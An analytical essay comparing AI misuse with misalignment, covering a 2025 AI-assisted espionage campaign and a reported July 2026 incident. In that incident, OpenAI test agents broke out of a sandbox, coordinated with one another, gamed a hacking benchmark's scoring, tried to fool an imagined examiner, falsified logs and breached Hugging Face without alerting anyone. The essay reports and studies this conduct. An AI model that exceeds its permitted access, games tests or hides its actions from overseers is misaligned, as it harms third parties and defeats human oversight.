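Acemoglu's own forecasts also make Corporation X look remote. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that AI would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.55% over the next decade, and that firms could profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. A technology that weak would not let a company enslave anyone. The part of his case that best fits his economics is the slower harm he mentions, in which companies damage democracy while pursuing profit.

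Changing the machine can be worthwhile even when the driver is malicious, so his example of a car is less helpful than it looks. He writes that no amount of safety research would have stopped a man from driving into a crowd in Charlottesville in 2017. That may be true of the cars of that year. But after a man drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, German media reported that its automatic brakes had stopped it and probably saved lives.

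### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, meaning that it is a tool people can and should keep control of and that its effects will spread over decades. They don't use the word to dismiss AI, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

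They expect the spread to be slow because companies have to turn a new method into products, and then people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. Caution slows the spread further where mistakes can do serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis.

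Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the misalignment account about where to break a causal chain. More capable systems may acquire more power, and powerful systems may escape control. In their telling, people who fear superintelligence have given up on breaking the link between capability and power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system will be benign. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but would keep the systems from getting power. They would have people audit and monitor systems, give each one only the access it needs for its job, make its actions reversible, and add circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them.

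They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. For example, a criminal might use AI to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the customer is a marketer or a thief, so training it to refuse will either block honest customers or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, and they also work against phishing emails written by people.

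Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. In the familiar thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system the chance. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They argue that systems have to behave well in small matters before people trust them with large ones. The harder case is a system that behaves well until it has power. They grant that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem and argue that better AI also helps people detect it.

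This reply is stronger when owners can see the misbehaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss how visible harm affects market forces, though their subject is careless companies. They point out that self-driving car companies with better safety records have mostly done better in the market. Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms have done, and companies have faced little market penalty. Everybody can see what went wrong when a robot steals paperclips, as with a car crash, but the harm from an agent that slants its reports a little each week would be harder to see, as with social media.

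Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, the risks that matter most are inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press, and concentration of power. These arise because people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, but the ranking does not quite put misuse first. Narayanan and Kapoor think such harms are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human survival. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission for a ranking of dangers that come from people.

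### What they have said in 2026

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but rejected their view of safety, citing the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. They answered him in May in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They granted that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, because "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

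Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to cope because defenders have coped before. For years, automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders got more out of them because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that when the first worms spread through the internet, the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" for a while, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect trouble again, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they want governments to help find and repair the weaknesses in these systems. They think restricting access to models would gain defenders a few months at most, because openly available models are only months behind the best.

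A day later Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, which continues their essay, published an analysis of Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. The two and their three co-authors criticised almost everything about the claim, but agreed that it added to the evidence that agents can work nearly alone on certain tasks for very long periods.

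Both concessions matter for misalignment. If an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, so can a misaligned agent with internet access and some skill at hacking. The company that builds a new agent is also usually the first to use it, and it doesn't have to wait for other firms to reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor made these concessions two months before the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents were running inside a developer's own test.

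### Routes to extinction that run through people

A 2025 study by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND gives the people account another kind of support. They examined how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate manipulation of the climate). In 2026 the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* used the study to argue that people are the danger. According to the columnist, all three routes require human action, and Vermeer's team wrote that even then "an actor would need to overcome significant constraints". Vermeer has also said that forecasts of extinction are better seen as prophecies, because each depends on untestable assumptions.

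Vermeer and his colleagues wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", but the columnist goes further than the study and says they thought the threats probably should be ruled out. The study also lists what an AI would need to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep running with nobody left to maintain it.

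The last of these shows why "requires human action" is weaker support for the people account than it sounds. A telephone fraudster can't empty a pensioner's account unless she goes to the bank and makes the transfer, but her part in it doesn't make her the source of the danger. The need for her action does help with prevention, because the bank clerk can question her before the money goes. Likewise, if every route to extinction passes through laboratories, missile crews or chemical plants, people at several points along the way can refuse.

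The study's question is also narrower than Carlsmith's. The catastrophe he considers is a permanent loss of human power, which people could survive. To cause that, an AI would not need to reach everyone or keep itself running without human help.

### What a ranking rests on

Ranking one danger above another can mean that the first is more likely, would be worse, will come sooner, or is something people can do more about. Critics often argue for one of these and then draw conclusions about all four.

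Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance every year that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe, while the chance that a misaligned system causes one is zero for ten years, because the systems are too weak, and 2% a year after that. The chance of getting through the first ten years without a misuse catastrophe is 0.995 to the tenth power, or about 95.1%, so the risk is about 4.9%. The table gives the total risk from each danger over longer periods, calculated as if the other did not exist.

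| Period (invented figures) | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.9% | 0% |
| 15 years | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 18.3% |

Misuse leads for about the first thirteen years, then misalignment overtakes it. Two people who agree on every number here could still rank the dangers differently if one is thinking about the next decade and the other about her children's lifetime.

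The crossing point also depends on severity. If a misalignment catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a misuse catastrophe, misalignment becomes the larger danger about three months into the eleventh year. How much people can reduce each danger may move that point back. A government might have money for only one of two programmes. One would remove a tenth of the yearly misuse hazard, and the other would remove a fortieth of the misalignment hazard, because nobody knows how to remove more. Over twenty years, the misuse programme lowers the total risk by about 0.9 percentage points and the misalignment programme by about 0.4. The government should then pay for the misuse programme, although misalignment is the larger danger.

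Acemoglu argues that misuse is the most immediate danger, but a later danger can still require work now. If that danger starts in ten years and researchers need fifteen to learn how to make systems safe, they are already late, even though the hazard is zero until then.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this exercise because they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". Insurers can price car accidents because there have been many similar ones, and poker players can calculate odds because they know the deck, but nobody has either basis for AI catastrophe. This is a fair warning about the numbers above and Carlsmith's. But a government with one budget still has to decide what to fund first, and its choice will imply a view of which danger is greater. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a judgment about likelihood when they say they describe what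 they see as the median outcome.

Instead of assigning probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish speculative risks from others. They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show that it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements would settle whether it was going to hit. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative, because more observation now would not reveal whether there will be one.

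The distinction is real, but until research resolves a speculative risk, we should worry about it as much as any other risk of the same size. Suppose one box holds nine white balls and one black ball, and a second box comes from a shelf where one box in ten holds only black balls and the rest hold only white. Someone who must draw one ball blind, and who loses everything if it is black, should fear both boxes equally. If she can look inside one first, she should choose the second, because that will show her which color she would draw. Speculative risks are excellent subjects for research for the same reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such research.

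### What the disputants disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined how people argue about these dangers in public. They studied 491 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews often about technology, released between 2018 and March 2026. They had three language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

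They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found that one person could not hold both in 82% of 9,182 pairs. For those pairs, the models looked for the premises where the two arguments first diverged. About 40% of these root disagreements were about causes and 26% were forecasts, while only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. The guests mostly dispute the kinds of claims the invented table assumes, such as when dangerous systems will arrive and whether people can recover from a failure.

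The study is less helpful on how many guests blame human misuse, because Koçak and colleagues sorted conclusions by subject and by how hopeful they were, and someone who blames misuse can be hopeful about one subject and gloomy about another. The clearest example is the roboticist Sergey Levine, who said that the current risks were about unreliable systems and human misuse, "rather than about systems being too capable or inherently dangerous". The models coded this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about safety and reliability. Another guest, Andrew Ng, ranked the concerns when he said that talk of AGI alignment distracts from immediate problems such as job losses.

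The most common story among the pessimists, told by twelve guests, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten of the optimists said there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. That is close to the denial claim, so the disagreement about extinction, at least on this podcast, is largely about whether the danger exists. The counts are rough because one host selected the guests and the models did the sorting. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

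The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from the published literature, classifies each risk by whether it results from a human decision or action, an AI system's decision or action, or something else. In the first release, in August 2024, coders attributed 51% of the 777 risks to AI, 34% to humans and 15% to neither or to something unclear. The team has added many more entries since.

These percentages do not show that machines are the greater danger. They count descriptions, so a danger that many authors mention, or that one author divides into ten kinds, counts many times, however unlikely it is. An AI system's "action" in this coding can also be a biased loan decision or a false statement from a chatbot. Most such cases involve nothing like the pursuit of power, so the 51% is not evidence for the misalignment account, just as Robodebt is not evidence against it.

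### Whether defences against misuse stop a misaligned system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the defences people need against misuse, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, will also protect against misaligned AI. If so, ranking misuse first would do almost no harm, because a government that did so would also get much of the protection it needs against misalignment. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes both their confidence that people can control AI without aligning it and the idea that speculative risks can be set aside.

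The strongest reply to the claim is that many defences against misuse work by keeping outsiders out, and a misaligned system may already have access. For example, a town waterworks might use an AI agent to adjust the dose of chlorine. A hacker who wants to poison the town has to get past a firewall, a login and an alarm for unfamiliar users. None of these will stop the agent, which is already inside and has its own login. But a valve that physically can't release more than a safe dose will stop both the hacker and the agent, because it doesn't depend on who gives the order.

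So the claim is partly right. Laboratories that screen every order for synthetic DNA, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would catch a dangerous order from a terrorist or from an AI. But a filter that looks for emails from suspicious senders would not catch one that an agent sends from its employer's account. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to use AI widely, to find software flaws, screen content and supervise other AI systems. If one model does much of this work and is misaligned, many defences could fail together. They recognise this danger in ordinary software, and recall how worms spread through the many computers that all ran Microsoft Windows.

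Their answer to the insider problem is to give no system much access. An agent with only the permissions its job requires can do only limited damage, and people can examine its internals, which they can't do with a human spy. They also expect supervisors to use simpler and more reliable AI systems to watch the capable ones. This is sensible advice, and if everyone followed it the misalignment account would be much less worrying. But they also describe the temptation to let AI do jobs from end to end as "ever-present", and they trust that companies will learn caution from the resulting failures. That works if the early failures are small and visible, which Carlsmith doubts.

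The ranking matters because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, some policies help against one danger and make the other worse. If the main threat is a superintelligence, it may be wise to let only a few well-guarded companies build powerful AI. If the main threat is people who abuse power, that policy gives a few companies more power, and it would be better to spread the technology widely, for instance by publishing the weights of models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course if that proves wrong. Changing course will be hard, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

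## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign: people directing a capable AI

People who rank misuse first can point to a real case. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that spies had used Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group").

### What Anthropic reported

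According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was behind it. The group targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and got into "a handful" of them.

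Anthropic estimates that Claude Code, a version of the model that writes and runs programs, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. (The company first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.)

People chose the targets. Anthropic wrote in a shorter announcement that people then had to step in at perhaps four to six points in each hacking campaign. They decided whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take and keep. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person needed two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the next step.

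The model also made mistakes that slowed the spies down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the labour, and is little evidence of who was in control. A landlord who hires a removal firm to evict a tenant does none of the lifting but still makes the decision. The figure also seems to leave out much of the human effort. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software framework that ran the model, and that people had done this beforehand.

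### Doubts about the spies and about the AI

The security news site SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the finding at the time. In December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies the risks of its most advanced models, gave Congress some of the reasons for the identification. In his testimony, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he cited the network the group used to hide itself, the match between its targets and China's known targets, and operators who kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped work on national holidays.

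Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for a Chinese state group to use a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one. She suspected the hackers wanted to be noticed. Office hours are easy to fake, so the network evidence matters more, and Klein said he could not share everything that pointed to China. The question of who employed the operators makes little difference to the people account, since people picked the targets whoever employed them.

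The other doubt, about how much the AI added, matters more here. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had described only off-the-shelf techniques and published none of the technical traces others would need to check its account. Klein replied that the company had shared the traces privately with its partners. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne made the same complaint in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) and suggested that the model's false reports might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

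A low success rate doesn't show that the AI added little, because the model saved labour. In a hypothetical comparison, ten skilled people working by hand might have broken into twelve of the thirty organisations, while one operator with the model broke into four. The operator would have broken into fewer organisations overall but far more per person, four against 1.2. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Part of the answer is that spies who target thirty organisations and need to get into only a few can put up with a tool that most customers would find too unreliable.

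Graham's preliminary estimate was that the model did the work of a ten-person team under one operator. That fits the top of Anthropic's range, which was 80% to 90% of the labour. If the model did 90%, the operator's output was ten times what one person could do alone. At 80%, it was five times.

Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks the model had sped up and which ones ordinary tools could have done just as well. Hackers had automated scanners long before they had language models, so the fair comparison is with one operator who has those scanners and no model. Anthropic's report doesn't contain enough detail to make that comparison. But Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques, which suggests the model mainly added speed and scale.

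Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was harsher. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, he told a senator alarmed by the case that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules to suit themselves. Anthropic does benefit when people think its models are powerful and its staff vigilant, although announcing that spies had used its product was presumably embarrassing. Its interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence.

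### Whether the pattern has held in 2026

Some of the later evidence also comes from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's way of working had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. One group, whose members included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, targeted roughly fifty organisations, and parts of its operation kept running while its members were away. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

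The FBI provides evidence from outside the company. On 13 November 2026 it warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub published it in July, and attackers had been using it against organisations around the world since at least August. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

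The magazine also reported that an attack through a backup service had given access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) corrects this, explaining that the figure counts sign-in attempts and that the FBI did not name any government department as breached.

Reports of attacks on governments are less certain. According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported on 4 December, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of using ARTEX to breach several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denies it. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the FBI's alert doesn't connect ARTEX with these breaches, and that investigators don't yet know whether the hackers obtained anything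 particularly sensitive.

People still choose the aim, but they need less skill to pursue it. In 2025 the sceptics could fairly stress how much human work had gone into GTG-1002's framework. Less than a year later anyone could download a framework such as ARTEX, which the FBI thinks allows people with minimal expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. ARTEX's author said he had meant it only for authorised testing and took it down in October, but copies still circulate.

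### The two-question test

People with better intentions and the same systems would clearly have avoided the harm in both cases. Security firms look for the same weaknesses with their clients' permission, and Graham noted that the GTG-1002 operators used many of the same tools. The view that the danger is people is strongest here, because people set the aim throughout and made the decisions to go ahead.

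If Claude had refused, GTG-1002 would have had to find several more skilled people or attack fewer organisations. A state can probably find those people, so a refusal might only have made the campaign slower and smaller. A lone criminal usually can't, so a refusal may prevent his attack altogether.

The answer also depends on which other models are available. Unlike the tired carpenter at the table saw, who doesn't go looking for a saw without a brake, an attacker looks for a model that won't refuse. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so its users choose one to connect. The FBI found that they mostly chose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly for their "lack of observable guardrails". By late 2026, an attacker refused by one company's model would often have switched to another's, but in 2025 there were fewer alternatives. Graham thought GTG-1002 had probably chosen Claude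 for its coding ability, and he expected many other models to be able to do the same work soon.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put the main defences outside the model, where they work whichever model the attacker uses. Refusals still help when the models that refuse are also the best ones, because attackers then have to use worse ones. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models in the period it reviewed, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, though its figures exclude any misuse it failed to detect.

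Neither case was a catastrophe. GTG-1002 got into a few organisations, and states were stealing secrets long before they had AI. Anyone who cites these attacks as evidence that misuse could be catastrophic has to extrapolate to more capable systems, as Carlsmith does for misalignment. The misuse argument has the advantage that people are already trying to do harm with AI, so nobody has to predict how the intention would arise.

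### Whom an obedient model is aligned with

Claude did most of what the spies asked, so in one sense it was aligned with them. But Anthropic forbids such attacks and trains its models to avoid causing harm, so Claude did not behave as its developer intended.

Graham testified that the operators had, in some instances, deceived the model about what the work was for. When Murray openly asked Claude Code for a hacking program, it refused. This suggests that the model was more a deceived helper than a knowing accomplice, and would have refused the work if it had known the truth. What went wrong therefore seems to have been mostly due to what it had been told.

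Shah and colleagues would therefore call the campaign misuse. But if Claude's training made it predictably bad at recognising a pretext, the harm came partly from the model, and by their broad definition the campaign was also misalignment.

A model that did whatever its user wanted would have served GTG-1002 even better. To refuse a user, a model has to put someone else's wishes first, and in practice the developer decides whose. That protects other people only if the developer means well. If the Chinese state had trained its own model, as Saade would have expected, the model could have been perfectly aligned with both its developer and its user, and the campaign's victims would have been no better off. Acemoglu makes the same point on a larger scale with Corporation X. The tension between making a model obedient and keeping it out of the wrong hands is sharper in scenarios where obedient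 AI leads to catastrophe.

The made-up results are the one part of the campaign that neither Anthropic nor the operators wanted. Murray writes that the model "lied to the attackers", which would take full agency, but he then calls the behaviour a classic hallucination, which is a failure of competence. Carlsmith could instead call it misalignment if training had rewarded the model for reports that sounded successful. Anthropic has published nothing that settles which it was. The made-up results only wasted the spies' time, but unwanted behaviour did far more damage in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had ordered an attack.

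## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI, one of its customers, asked the next day whether its own data was safe. By 20 July OpenAI's staff had evidence that the intruder was a large group of their own AI agents, which had been taking a test of hacking skill.

No person chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas people chose the targets of GTG-1002. The people account and the misalignment account therefore both have to explain the breach, and good evidence about it is available. Most of that evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. In one, OpenAI described its systems, its staff's decisions and its training methods. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined what the agents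 did and wrote. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The test and the warnings

OpenAI tests new models for dangerous abilities before it decides what safeguards they need. One of these tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified flaw and asks it to use that flaw to fetch a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. It switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, because a filtered model would have scored below its real ability.

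The agents in the breach ran on two models. About 95% of them used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was similar in size and already available to the public.

The trouble began in May, during training. The agents got their software from a shared internal package store, one of the few things they could reach from inside the sandbox. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to break through the store to the internet and failed. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file, left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own.

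| Date | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Turn the store into a message board | Had given all of them the same login |
| 26 May | Reach the internet through a flaw in the store | A team notices the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gain an administrator's control of the store during an ExploitGym run | An alarm leads staff to the test, and they decide it need not stop |
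| 4–7 July | Bring the store down with heavy traffic | Find the intrusion, close the gaps they know of, and restart the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reach the internet through a different flaw, and find passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed | Do not notice |
| 11–13 July | Attack Hugging Face | Do not notice |
| 19–25 July | Gain control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | A new alarm leads them to the link with Hugging Face, and they shut the research model down |

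The staff who answered the alarm on 27 June had already seen that agents were using the store as a message board. On 5 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or why it mattered. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

### The attack

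In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra said that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work alone. On the evening of 8 July one of them, which described its task as impossible in its log, used the store to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than fifty agents were using the new board. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some were assigning work to many of the others.

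Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They didn't submit the flags straight away because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check, in which an examiner would read their logs and reject any flag they had got in the wrong way. Hundreds of them worked for days on ways to fool this examiner. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without this work.

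The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Platformer reported Cotra's finding that most of the agents broke in to look for information about how the test was scored, not to steal the answers, as many people had assumed. An AI model classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour by their main target. It listed the scoring system for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30, but the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

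The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from one compromised machine to administrator's access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They never found a way to fool the scorer. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs, though the investigators could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

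### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their own report gives 26 June as the formal start of the period, but almost everything they read dates from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the training incidents in May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

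The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Most were far too long for a person to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once it summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

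The roughly 285 transcripts they first worked with covered only about 30% of the activity on the board. They pointed out the gap, and the final set covered a little over 90%. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and allowed them to quote thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

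The outsiders could therefore study the agents closely but could hardly study the management, so the evidence about missed alarms and faulty training comes from OpenAI itself. The company's admissions are believable because they are embarrassing, but its reassurances need more checking, especially its claim that the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the attack.

### The case that people failed

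The technology columnist Parmy Olson writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that "the danger is real, but the failures were human". She points to inadequate testing safeguards and the warnings that OpenAI did not act on. She also objects to calling AI companies "labs", since they are businesses that hope to raise billions of dollars. Michael Hiltzik, the Los Angeles Times columnist who used the RAND study to argue that people are the danger, quotes Melanie Mitchell's view that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

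The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks the agents "were not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server, which he doesn't consider cheating or hacking. He cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who called accounts of the agents' independence "dangerously misleading", and a September analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that traced the breach to human decisions. He also quotes Eryk Salvaggio's complaint that the people who build these systems hide behind the results and blame "a system from nowhere".

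OpenAI's report gives these critics stronger evidence than most of them use, because it shows that training had rewarded this kind of conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time, and was rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model.

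The agents' persistence made things worse. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had built a model that rarely gave up, allowed it far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and gave it tasks that nobody could show were possible.

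All of this supports the responsibility claim, and the US trade regulator, which regards agents as their companies' tools, would presumably agree. But Hiltzik goes too far when he writes that such agents are "still under their handlers' control". From 11 to 13 July the handlers did not know that an attack was under way, so they were not in control of the agents, even if the agents would have stopped when told to.

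### The case that the agents did it

Someone can believe the danger came from the machines and still think OpenAI behaved badly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' original instructions concerned ExploitGym, and that later assignments came from other agents. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

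The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond the task. The investigators checked between ten and thirty transcripts for agents that took the attack to be an intended part of the test, and found none. One agent wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A third found a working email login and asked the board whether to write to a researcher for access to a dataset. A fourth vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a person, and the third dropped the idea. Such concerns about limits only rarely changed what an agent did. None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

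At least 20% of the agents also showed a clear interest in falsifying their logs, and about 7% managed it in small experiments. Almost all of this was meant to deceive the imaginary examiner. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive people, such as a harmful change to Hugging Face's code that an agent had labelled as routine diagnostics. OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to deceive its human reviewers. A defender of the misalignment account who worries about systems that hide from their overseers can cite the skill these agents developed, but not an intention to deceive people.

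The case is also mixed evidence for instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's argument relies. Of the 100 agents analyzed that joined the attack, 66 showed a general interest in acquiring passwords and shared infrastructure, as he would predict, and they did so on a real network rather than in a game of hide and seek. But he also expects agents to keep themselves running, and many of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs. That may be consistent with his argument, because an agent has less reason to protect itself if other agents will pursue the same goal.

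OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company's technical report describes this as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents, but its own timeline makes that hard to accept. Agents had already faced impossible tasks, left each other notes and broken out to the internet in May, and had taken over the store in June. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys left from the earlier break-ins and used them to regain control of the store.

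### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes her as saying that, compared with earlier hacks, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks future groups of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could hide the problem.

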